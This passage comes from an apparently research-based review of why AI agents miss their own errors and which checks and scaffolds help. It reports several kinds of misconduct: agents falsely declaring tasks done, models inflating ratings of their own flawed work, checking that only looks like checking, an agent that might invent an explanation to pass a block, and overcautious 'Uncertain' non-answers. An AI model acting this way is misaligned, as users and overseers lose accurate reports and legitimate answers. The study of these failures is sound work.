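Models also rate their own finished work too generously. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models repair real software and rate how likely each repair was to be correct. The projects' tests determined which repairs worked. When GPT-5 saw the repairs in a new conversation, presented as a user's message, it rated the working repair higher in 99 percent of pairs of one working and one faulty repair. This fell to 92 percent when GPT-5 had written the repair earlier in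 the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the repair in the same response. Ratings rose most for faulty repairs.

In a separate comparison, Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure code in a new conversation and said either that the models themselves had written it, that another model had, or nothing about its author. A model's average ratings changed little, typically by less than half a point out of 10. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs, presented as its own work from earlier in the conversation, it still ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly. The bias was generally strongest when models rated work they had actually written, but it also appeared in some tests with work from other sources, such as prewritten responses to scam emails.

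An agent's reluctance to question its own text doesn't fully explain why it accepts the 4.0 percent return rate. The rate comes from a tool, so the agent should be more willing to question it than something it wrote itself. But agents often accept wrong values from tools when the values look normal, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment the calculator placement raised Llama-3.3-70B's corrections on arithmetic by only 3.3 points. Reluctance to question its own text would matter more once the agent had written the rate into its plan or report.

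### An auditor from another model

If agents are too lenient with their own work, a different auditor should find more errors. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses agents to install software and fill it with realistic data. One agent sets up the software and records evidence, such as screenshots and logs. An auditor then inspects the evidence and files, and can also run the software. For ten applications, the researchers compared audits by the model that had done the work with audits by a different model.

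The other model found an average of 2.1 further issues per application. In the self-audit of OpenELIS, a laboratory program, for instance, the model accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the script that loaded the data and found that the values were written directly into the code, although comments in the code listed health authorities as the source. Most of the further issues were low to moderate in severity, and both kinds of audit found every critical issue.

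Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to "self-confirmation bias". But the comparison changed both the model and whether it was auditing its own work. The other model may have known more about medical data, or made different mistakes, in which case the result supports the shared-mistake explanation instead. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have to use the same auditing model and change only who appeared to have done the work.

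### Training rewards the finished task

Developers often train agents by rewarding a correct final result on a task. When the answer is already right, the agent gets the same reward whether it checks its work carefully or only appears to. If the grader looks only at the answer, a contradiction between two figures in the agent's report doesn't lower the reward either. An agent might therefore learn to produce text that resembles checking without learning to find errors. If so, training agents directly on checking should make them better at it.

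Tsui's training experiment supports this prediction. He first counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets used to train models. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. More than 98 percent of the examples came from non-mathematical subsets, but the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself and not just more mathematics.

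Luo and colleagues found a similar benefit in agents. They had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model only on the checks and repairs. The three models they trained this way solved 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points more terminal tasks than before. They also solved 4.5 to 8.6 points more than models trained on the stronger model's complete solutions, which makes it more likely that the checking and repairing mattered, not just the extra training. But the researchers measured solved tasks, so we can't tell whether the models detected more errors or repaired them better.

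Developers can also reward models for correcting their answers. Communications of the ACM's *self correction in large language models* describes one such method, Google DeepMind's SCoRe, which trains a model through trial and error.

These experiments show that suitable training can improve self-correction, but not that rewarding only the outcome causes poor checking. Tsui trained models to imitate examples, as did Luo and colleagues, and neither study compared rewarding the outcome with rewarding an accurate check. To make that comparison, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, reward one only for correct results and the other also for correct verdicts on its own work, and measure how often each detects its own errors.

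Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Rewarding only the outcome still encourages useful checks indirectly, because a check that leads to a repair turns a failed task into a successful one. Tsui argues that training on outcomes exposes models to errors and corrections that polished human examples leave out. Reasoning models, many of which were trained this way, had little or no blind spot in his tests.

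*First Try Matters* (2025) gives a less favourable picture of reasoning models. It separated the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflections after it. Usually, less than 2 percent of the reflections changed a wrong answer into a right one. The total includes reflections on correct answers, which had nothing to correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models caught their errors. Tsui's result may differ because he inserted errors into the models' text, whereas these models had reached their wrong answers themselves and may have repeated the same reasoning when they reflected.

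### A check has a cost

A check uses time, text and tool calls, and it may delay an answer that is already correct. Skipping it can be reasonable when errors are rare. A check is worth its cost when:

p × d × L > c

An agent should check a result when p is greater than c / (d × L), where p is the chance that the result is wrong, c is the cost of the check, d is the check's detection rate, and L is the loss avoided by catching an error.

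Suppose a check catches 60 percent of errors, and each error it catches saves the user 100 minutes. If the check is to add up two groups, which takes one minute, it saves time overall when more than 1.7 percent of such results are wrong. If the check is to look up the figure in a second database, which takes 30 minutes, it saves time overall only when more than half are wrong. Catching an error in an early figure usually saves more time than catching one in a late figure, because more of the later steps depend on it.

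Repairing errors exposed by the first checks raised terminal agents' success rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points. If a wrong solution is worth nothing, checking and repairing were worthwhile as long as together they cost less than 18.5 percent of the value of a solved task. False alarms lower this limit somewhat, since agents may spend time on a correct solution or damage it.

If agents follow such a rule, even if only as a habit learned in training, they should check more when errors are likely or serious and when checking takes little effort. The evidence mostly contradicts this. Terminal agents checked almost every complete solution. Claude Opus 5.5 used about the same share of its tool calls for testing whether or not its previous stage had failed. In *First Try Matters*, models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although they reached their first answer sooner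 on the easy ones, which may have left more room for reflection.

Records of office and scientific software tasks in *Gym-Anything* are harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash inspected its work after making changes in 91 percent of its successful runs but only 70 percent of its failed ones. Under the cost rule, it would have checked more where errors were more likely. In failed runs, though, it may often have had no finished work to inspect, since it spent 78 percent of its steps repeating actions that had no effect, compared with 39 percent in successful runs.

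In the same study, the agents that set up software sometimes declared the job done without running the software. When the researchers told them to reread the instructions and complete anything they had skipped, the agents did many of the missing steps. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the agents had lost track of the requirements after hundreds of thousands of tokens, though saving effort could also explain why they stopped early.

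Effort is also a poor explanation for why an agent doesn't add up the figures in a report, because addition takes so little. But checking may be worth less to the agent than to the user. If training rewards only the finished answer and not the figures that led to it, the agent gains little from checking them, even when an error would matter a lot to the user. In that case, whether a check is worth the effort to the agent depends on how it was trained.

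### Telling the explanations apart

The clearest way to separate the possible explanations is to move an identical claim from a model's own text to another place in the conversation. The error and the model's knowledge stay the same, and checking the claim takes about as much work, so neither a shared mistake nor the effort of checking predicts the large differences that Tsui and Chen et al. found. But these experiments don't separate the effect of authorship from that of training. A model may have learned to leave its own text alone, as Tsui's training experiment suggests.

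When a model's test passes a wrong program and rejects the correct one, the best explanation is that the model made the same mistake in both the program and the test. Reluctance to question its own work might lead a model to skip a test or excuse a failure, but it wouldn't make a test reject correct code. Models also caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own errors when the errors seemed to be a user's, which suggests that this reluctance explains only part of the problem.

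Other results fit several explanations. An auditor from another model finds more issues either because it makes different mistakes or because it is less lenient. Wang and colleagues examined failed multi-agent runs and found that they usually contained evidence against the error. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of these runs, but no response removed the wrong information. Agents may have discounted the evidence because it contradicted their own earlier text, because training had not taught them to use it, or because a correction would have delayed the answer. A shared mistake is less likely where the evidence was already in view, though agents can misread evidence.

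The packaging task could separate three of the explanations. Researchers could have three auditors check the agent's return rates: the agent itself in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, and a different model. Only the auditor in the original conversation would see the first agent's reasoning. If the new conversation helped, the agent's attachment to its own text or reasoning would be a likely cause. If only the different model found the 500 missing orders, a shared mistake would be more likely, assuming the two models were equally good at finding errors in work they hadn't produced. Raising the number of steps needed to count the orders would then show how much the effort of checking matters.

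## What makes self-checking more reliable?

Developers can train a model to check its work better, add checks to the scaffold, or change the order of the agent's steps. Asking an agent for more checks is easy, but the effect varies. In Kraishan's experiment, telling agents to check after every tool call made almost no difference. Codex, however, missed far fewer failures after Cao and colleagues told it what its checks were for.

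The remedies in this table act on different stages of a check. Their developers also measured different things, so the table doesn't show which one works best.

| Remedy | What it aims to improve | Measured gain | Compared with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a stronger model's checks and repairs | Detection and repair | 4.49 to 8.61 points more tasks solved | Training on the stronger model's complete runs | Thousands of training runs, but little or no extra cost per task |
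| Fixed rules for tool results | Starting a check and getting around the error | 17.2 points more tasks solved | The same agents without the rules | About 7% |
| A plan before the work and a review after it | Choice of what to look for | Rate of stated data problems up from 0.74 to 0.90 | The same model without these steps | About 36% more tokens |
| Targeted questions about a finished answer | Detection | 71% of wrong answers detected, up from 48% | An agent that solved the whole task again | Up to three extra questions per round |
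| An audit of each reasoning step | Detection before the agent acts | 9% of steps flagged as unsupported, down from 24% | A debate between several agents | Up to ten rounds of audit and repair |

### Training on a stronger model's checks

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns by imitating the work of a stronger one (the teacher). The student ordinarily trains on the teacher's complete runs, which show the teacher checking its own solutions. In use, however, the student has to check its own solutions, which are usually worse and contain different mistakes.

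The training method of Luo and colleagues, called Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation, removes this mismatch:

- the student works on a task until it has a complete solution
- the teacher takes over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any defect and check again
- the researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the task's official test
- they delete the instruction, because the student won't receive it in use
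- they train the student to imitate only the teacher's part, with its own part serving as context

If a student had written the faulty packaging script, for example, the teacher might add up the two groups, notice the 500 missing orders and repair the date handling. The student would learn to imitate the addition and the repair, but not the faulty script. When the student's solution is correct, the student learns how to confirm a result and stop.

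The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models this way, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models by ordinary distillation on the same tasks. Each method used about 7,500 examples per model.

| Student | Tasks solved before training | After ordinary distillation | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
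| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

The gains were 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points over the base models and 4.49 to 8.61 over ordinary distillation. The new method also harmed other skills less. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, ordinary distillation lowered the models' scores by 6.4 to 25.9 points. With the new method, one model lost 2.2 points and the other two gained 2.2 and 4.3.

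Better checking accounts for only part of these gains. On average, 5.5 of the 12.7 points gained over the base models came from better first solutions, before any check on a complete solution, and the other 7.2 came from later work. Of the 7.1 points gained over ordinary distillation, only about 3 came from later work. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair may also influence earlier decisions, but they do not establish the cause.

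They also tested whether the student has to write the solutions itself. In every case, the teacher checked the solutions, but different models wrote them. Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3 percent of tasks after training on checks of its own solutions, compared with 29.2 percent after training on checks of the teacher's. Training on checks of solutions from the two other Qwen models resulted in 31.5 and 31.8 percent. The order fits the idea behind the method, but each figure is an average of only three evaluation runs, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

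Most of the cost comes before the agent is in use, because developers need a stronger teacher, thousands of tasks with reliable tests and a model they can retrain. After training, the students took 12 to 36 percent fewer turns than before on tasks that all three versions of a model had solved. They wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but had to reread the record of the run less often, so the total token cost was 0.3 to 22.4 percent lower.

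### Fixed rules for tool results

A check doesn't have to depend on the model. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, gave agents a program that tests every tool result against fixed rules. In the main experiment, the program derived these rules from error-free runs on other tasks. It might learn, for instance, that:

- a certain field is always present
- a price is always positive
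- an order's status is one of a few known values
- one number always follows from another by the same formula

The program adopts a rule only if there were enough examples and the rule held in all of them. When a tool result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result on unchanged but adds a notice that describes what is wrong and lists available tools that could help the agent recover. The agent can use one of these tools, repeat the call or ignore the notice.

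Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 tasks in which a tool returned a silent error. The monitor raised the number of completed attempts from 35 of 320 (10.9 percent) to 90 (28.1 percent). A fifth model went from 5 completed tasks to 20 of 80. The agents' standard instructions already told them to inspect unexpected tool outputs, so the monitor helped where a general instruction had not been enough.

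The researchers then varied the notice, and telling agents what to do next appeared to matter more than telling them what had gone wrong. Agents that received a warning without the list of recovery tools did no better than agents without a monitor. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Replacing a general warning with an exact description of the fault made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 18 points.

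In a separate comparison with two models, the notices raised completion by 15 points and the cost by 7 percent. A reviewer model that checked each tool call before it ran raised completion by 3.75 points, which could be due to chance, and the cost by 498 percent. Panthi and Abdelfattah adapted this reviewer from another paper and gave it a different model, so better tuning might improve its results.

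Monitors also test only what tools return, so they would miss a mistake that the agent makes later in its own arithmetic. A return rate of 4.0 percent would also pass a rule that rates must be positive, even if it was wrong. In a simulated shop, one rule resembled a result audit because it required the payment for an order to equal the total price of its items. When a fault broke this rule, one model completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the notice. Another model gained 6 points with the notice, which could be due to chance. Most attempts succeeded despite the fault, so there was little room for improvement.

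The monitors caught only about 46 percent of faults modelled on real incidents. They found 83 percent of faults in structured values, such as numbers, but only 22 percent of those hidden in plausible text. False alarms were rare but not harmless. In 114 pairs of runs without a fault, the monitors' notices coincided with five additional successes and five additional failures. On the least favourable reading of the results, a monitor would be worth having only if about a third of tasks contained a fault.

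RADAR, the system presented in *Fail Loudly*, is stricter because it rejects faulty data operations before they run. In one case, an agent tried to join two tables without a key, the shared column that shows which rows belong together. RADAR rejected the join, and the agent matched the entries by rank instead. On three data-analysis benchmarks, RADAR improved performance and reduced silent errors and the number of runs without a result. A similar rule, such as one that rejects any grouping that loses rows without explanation, could have stopped the packaging script.

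### Planning before the work

Agents can also miss a problem because their routine doesn't include a check for it. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* by giving agents raw data with hidden problems, such as mixed units or missing coverage. They scored separately whether the prepared data were correct and whether the agent had stated the problems as caveats.

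The Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve scaffold has four phases. First, the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the files it may need and the topics its answer should cover. It then does the work and reviews the submitted answer together with the result of an automatic format check. If the answer fails the review, the model tries again with corrections or the scaffold refers the case to a person.

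With this scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of stated caveats was 0.90, up from 0.74 for the same model with the same tools and step limit but no scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, reached 0.85 without the scaffold. Haiku used 36% more tokens per task on average with the scaffold, but still cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet at list prices.

Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute the improvement mainly to planning, not to self-critique. Their numerical breakdown applies to the overall task score, which rose by 0.181, from 0.71 to 0.90:

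| Source of the change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Better first attempts after planning | +0.103 |
| Acceptance of answers with harmless formatting errors | +0.087 |
| Review and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks on which the scaffold did worse | −0.019 |

Nearly half of the score gain therefore did not come from checking. Haiku often wrapped an acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, which the original scoring program rejected and the new scaffold accepted. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, since rescoring old answers showed that it could explain anywhere from 14 to 71 percent of the gain.

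The review may have helped so little because it had no new evidence about the numbers. It relied on the submitted answer and a format check, and did not recalculate anything from the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest letting it run short tests on the finished files.

A higher caveat rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong figures, because the scoring program recognized caveats by keywords, and an agent could get credit for mentioning a problem it had not fixed. Two weaker models did not benefit from the scaffold at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed instructions poorly, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of room in its context window.

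### Questions aimed at likely errors

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepVerifier, a system that checks answers from agents that research questions on the web. It looks for weak points rather than solving the whole task again, since a second attempt may repeat the agent's mistake.

The researchers first built a rubric, a list of typical errors to look for. Two annotators compared failed runs with human solutions and identified 555 errors, which the researchers sorted into 13 types. The most common errors involved finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence. DeepVerifier then checks a new answer in these steps:

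- it summarizes which sources the agent visited and what it found there
- it compares the agent's behaviour with the list of typical errors
- it writes up to three questions that could confirm or refute a doubtful claim
- a web agent looks up the answers
- a judge rates the original answer from 1 (entirely wrong) to 4 (entirely right)

A question might be whether a source contains the figure the agent took from it. For the packaging report, suitable questions would be how many orders the file contains and how many the script counted.

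Wan and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong:

| Version | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers rejected | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 76% |
| Without targeted questions: an agent checks the whole answer | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 67% |
| Without looking anything up: a model only judges the answer | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 57% |

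Of all the answers, 53 percent were correct, and an answer that passed the check by the model that looked nothing up was hardly more likely to be correct. The full system found far more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Overall, it judged only three more answers correctly than the version without targeted questions. Its advantage is therefore greatest where missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

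The agent can also use the feedback to try again. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 52 percent correctly at first. Its accuracy peaked at 60.1 percent around the fourth round of feedback and was about 59 percent after ten rounds. It corrected many wrong answers in the early rounds, but in later rounds it corrected fewer and kept changing some correct answers to wrong ones.

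Wan and colleagues measured this gain against the agent's first answers. Comparing it with plain retries that use the same amount of compute would show how much the questions themselves contributed. This matters because in Tao and Yin's experiment, a plain retry did at least as well as an instruction to check. The models Wan and colleagues tested are also old, so the gain may be different for current agents.

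### Auditing the reasoning before acting

DeepVerifier checks a finished answer, when the agent may already have acted on an error. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) moves the check earlier, before the agent acts or saves a conclusion in its memory.

In a method called SAVER, the model writes four lines of reasoning in different styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. The method selects two that differ in structure and audits every step for faults such as a missing assumption, a circular argument or an inference without support. The model repairs only the faulty steps, then repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the model had guessed that an arena had 3,700 seats because similar arenas had 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged the guess, and the model replaced it with a figure from a source.

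On one question-answering benchmark, the audit flagged 9.1 percent of steps in SAVER's final reasoning, compared with 23.9 percent after a debate between several agents and 27.4 percent after ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But Yuan and colleagues used the same audit procedure to improve the reasoning and to score it. A fault that the audit can't detect would remain after the repairs and not count in the score.

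The accuracy of the answers provides an independent test, and removing the audit or the repairs hardly changed it. SAVER answered 43.7 percent of the questions exactly right, compared with 43.8 percent without the audit and 44.0 percent without the repairs. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored only 38.3 percent, but these results suggest that SAVER's gain came from something other than the audit, perhaps from choosing among several attempts. The experiment used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues note that the extra rounds may be unnecessary for simple tasks.

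### When criticism makes results worse

More criticism can make a model too cautious or too trusting. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested five models in pipelines where several agents assess a scientific claim. The tests covered biomedical claims, artificial statistical experiments and the novelty of research ideas. The aim was to reduce the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false (100 percent minus the pass reliability).

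Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious. They often answered "Uncertain" instead of giving a verdict that might be wrong, and so failed to accept true claims. In many conditions they accepted no claims at all, which left the false discovery rate (the share of accepted claims that are false) undefined.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim. Its false discovery rate was 0.75, meaning three out of four accepted claims were false. When a model accepts almost everything, this rate mainly reflects the share of false claims in the test, but it still shows that the pipeline had filtered out very little.

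Repeated self-criticism and revision increased the false discovery rate in all the models tested. Developers who add a critic should therefore count the wrong results it passes, the correct results it rejects and the cases it leaves undecided. They need all three counts because a critic could achieve a low false discovery rate by approving almost nothing.

### An order of checks for one figure

The remedies suggest a practical order of steps for checking a single computed figure, such as the 4.0 percent return rate. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but usually on other kinds of work.

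| Step | In the packaging example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the expected range beforehand | A rate near the old 8 percent, from groups that cover all 4,000 orders | Related designs, but apparently no controlled test |
| 2. Recompute by another route | Subtract the old orders and returns from the totals | Tested for second attempts; works only with sound data |
| 3. Reconcile adjacent figures | Compare 2,000 + 1,500 with 4,000 | Tests of similar checks, with mixed results |
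| 4. Get a review from a fresh context or another model | Give the reviewer the file and the figures | Tested, with modest gains |
| 5. Block the report while a difference is unexplained | No report until the 500 orders are accounted for | Tested for data operations, not for whole reports |

The agent has to write down the expected range before it sees the result, because afterwards it can justify almost any number. For the new packaging, it might expect a rate between 6 and 10 percent. If the result is 4.0 percent, the agent should check it more closely but not automatically reject it, since the packaging could have worked that well.

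*Kepler* (2026) describes an agent that applies this idea to the puzzle games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Before a move, the agent's own model of the game predicts the outcome. If the prediction is wrong, a program cancels the rest of the plan and shows the agent the mismatch. If there is no prediction, the move goes ahead with the label "unverified", so the check works only when the agent makes a specific prediction.

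For the second step, the agent should avoid the most error-prone part of the calculation. The file contains 4,000 orders and 320 returns. Subtracting the 2,000 old orders and their 160 returns leaves 2,000 new orders and 160 returns, a return rate of 8.0 percent. This calculation doesn't need the dates of the new orders. It could also be wrong if some of the unreadable dates belonged to old orders, but the gap between 4.0 and 8.0 percent shows that something needs explaining. Rerunning the script would not reveal the problem, just as second attempts in Tao and Yin's experiment never succeeded when they received the same faulty data.

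An agent with two different rates should trace both back to the orders they include rather than choose the one that looks better. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models from two families attempt 86 competition mathematics problems, eight times each. The eight attempts contained a correct answer far more often than the models could pick it out.

The third step takes only an addition, so an agent with little time could start there. In *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark of agents that work with data, one agent made an error like the 500 missing orders when it left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Its figures could still have agreed with one another, so the comparison has to include the number of records in all the sources. In AppWorld, checks that compared matching lists caught the failures that standard checks had missed, but the monitor's rule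 for payment totals brought no clear gain.

A fresh reviewer should see the question, the data and the figures, but not the reasoning that led to the figures. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts that contained 150 inserted errors. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that are right. A review in a new session scored 28.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for a single review in the original session and 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. The new session requires one extra run. Another model may find more errors because it makes different mistakes.

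The scaffold should enforce the last step, because agents often note a serious flaw but leave it in the report. A program can reject the packaging report until the groups match the total or an explanation accounts for all 500 orders. The explanation also needs checking, because the agent could invent one to get past the block.

The agent also needs a way to finish when it can't find the cause. It could state that 500 orders are missing and that the return rate is unknown. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) supports this option. In its tests of scientific questions and claims, withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced risk, even where accuracy improved little. Developers can check that the agent doesn't withhold too much by including reports with correct figures in their tests and counting how many the block stops.
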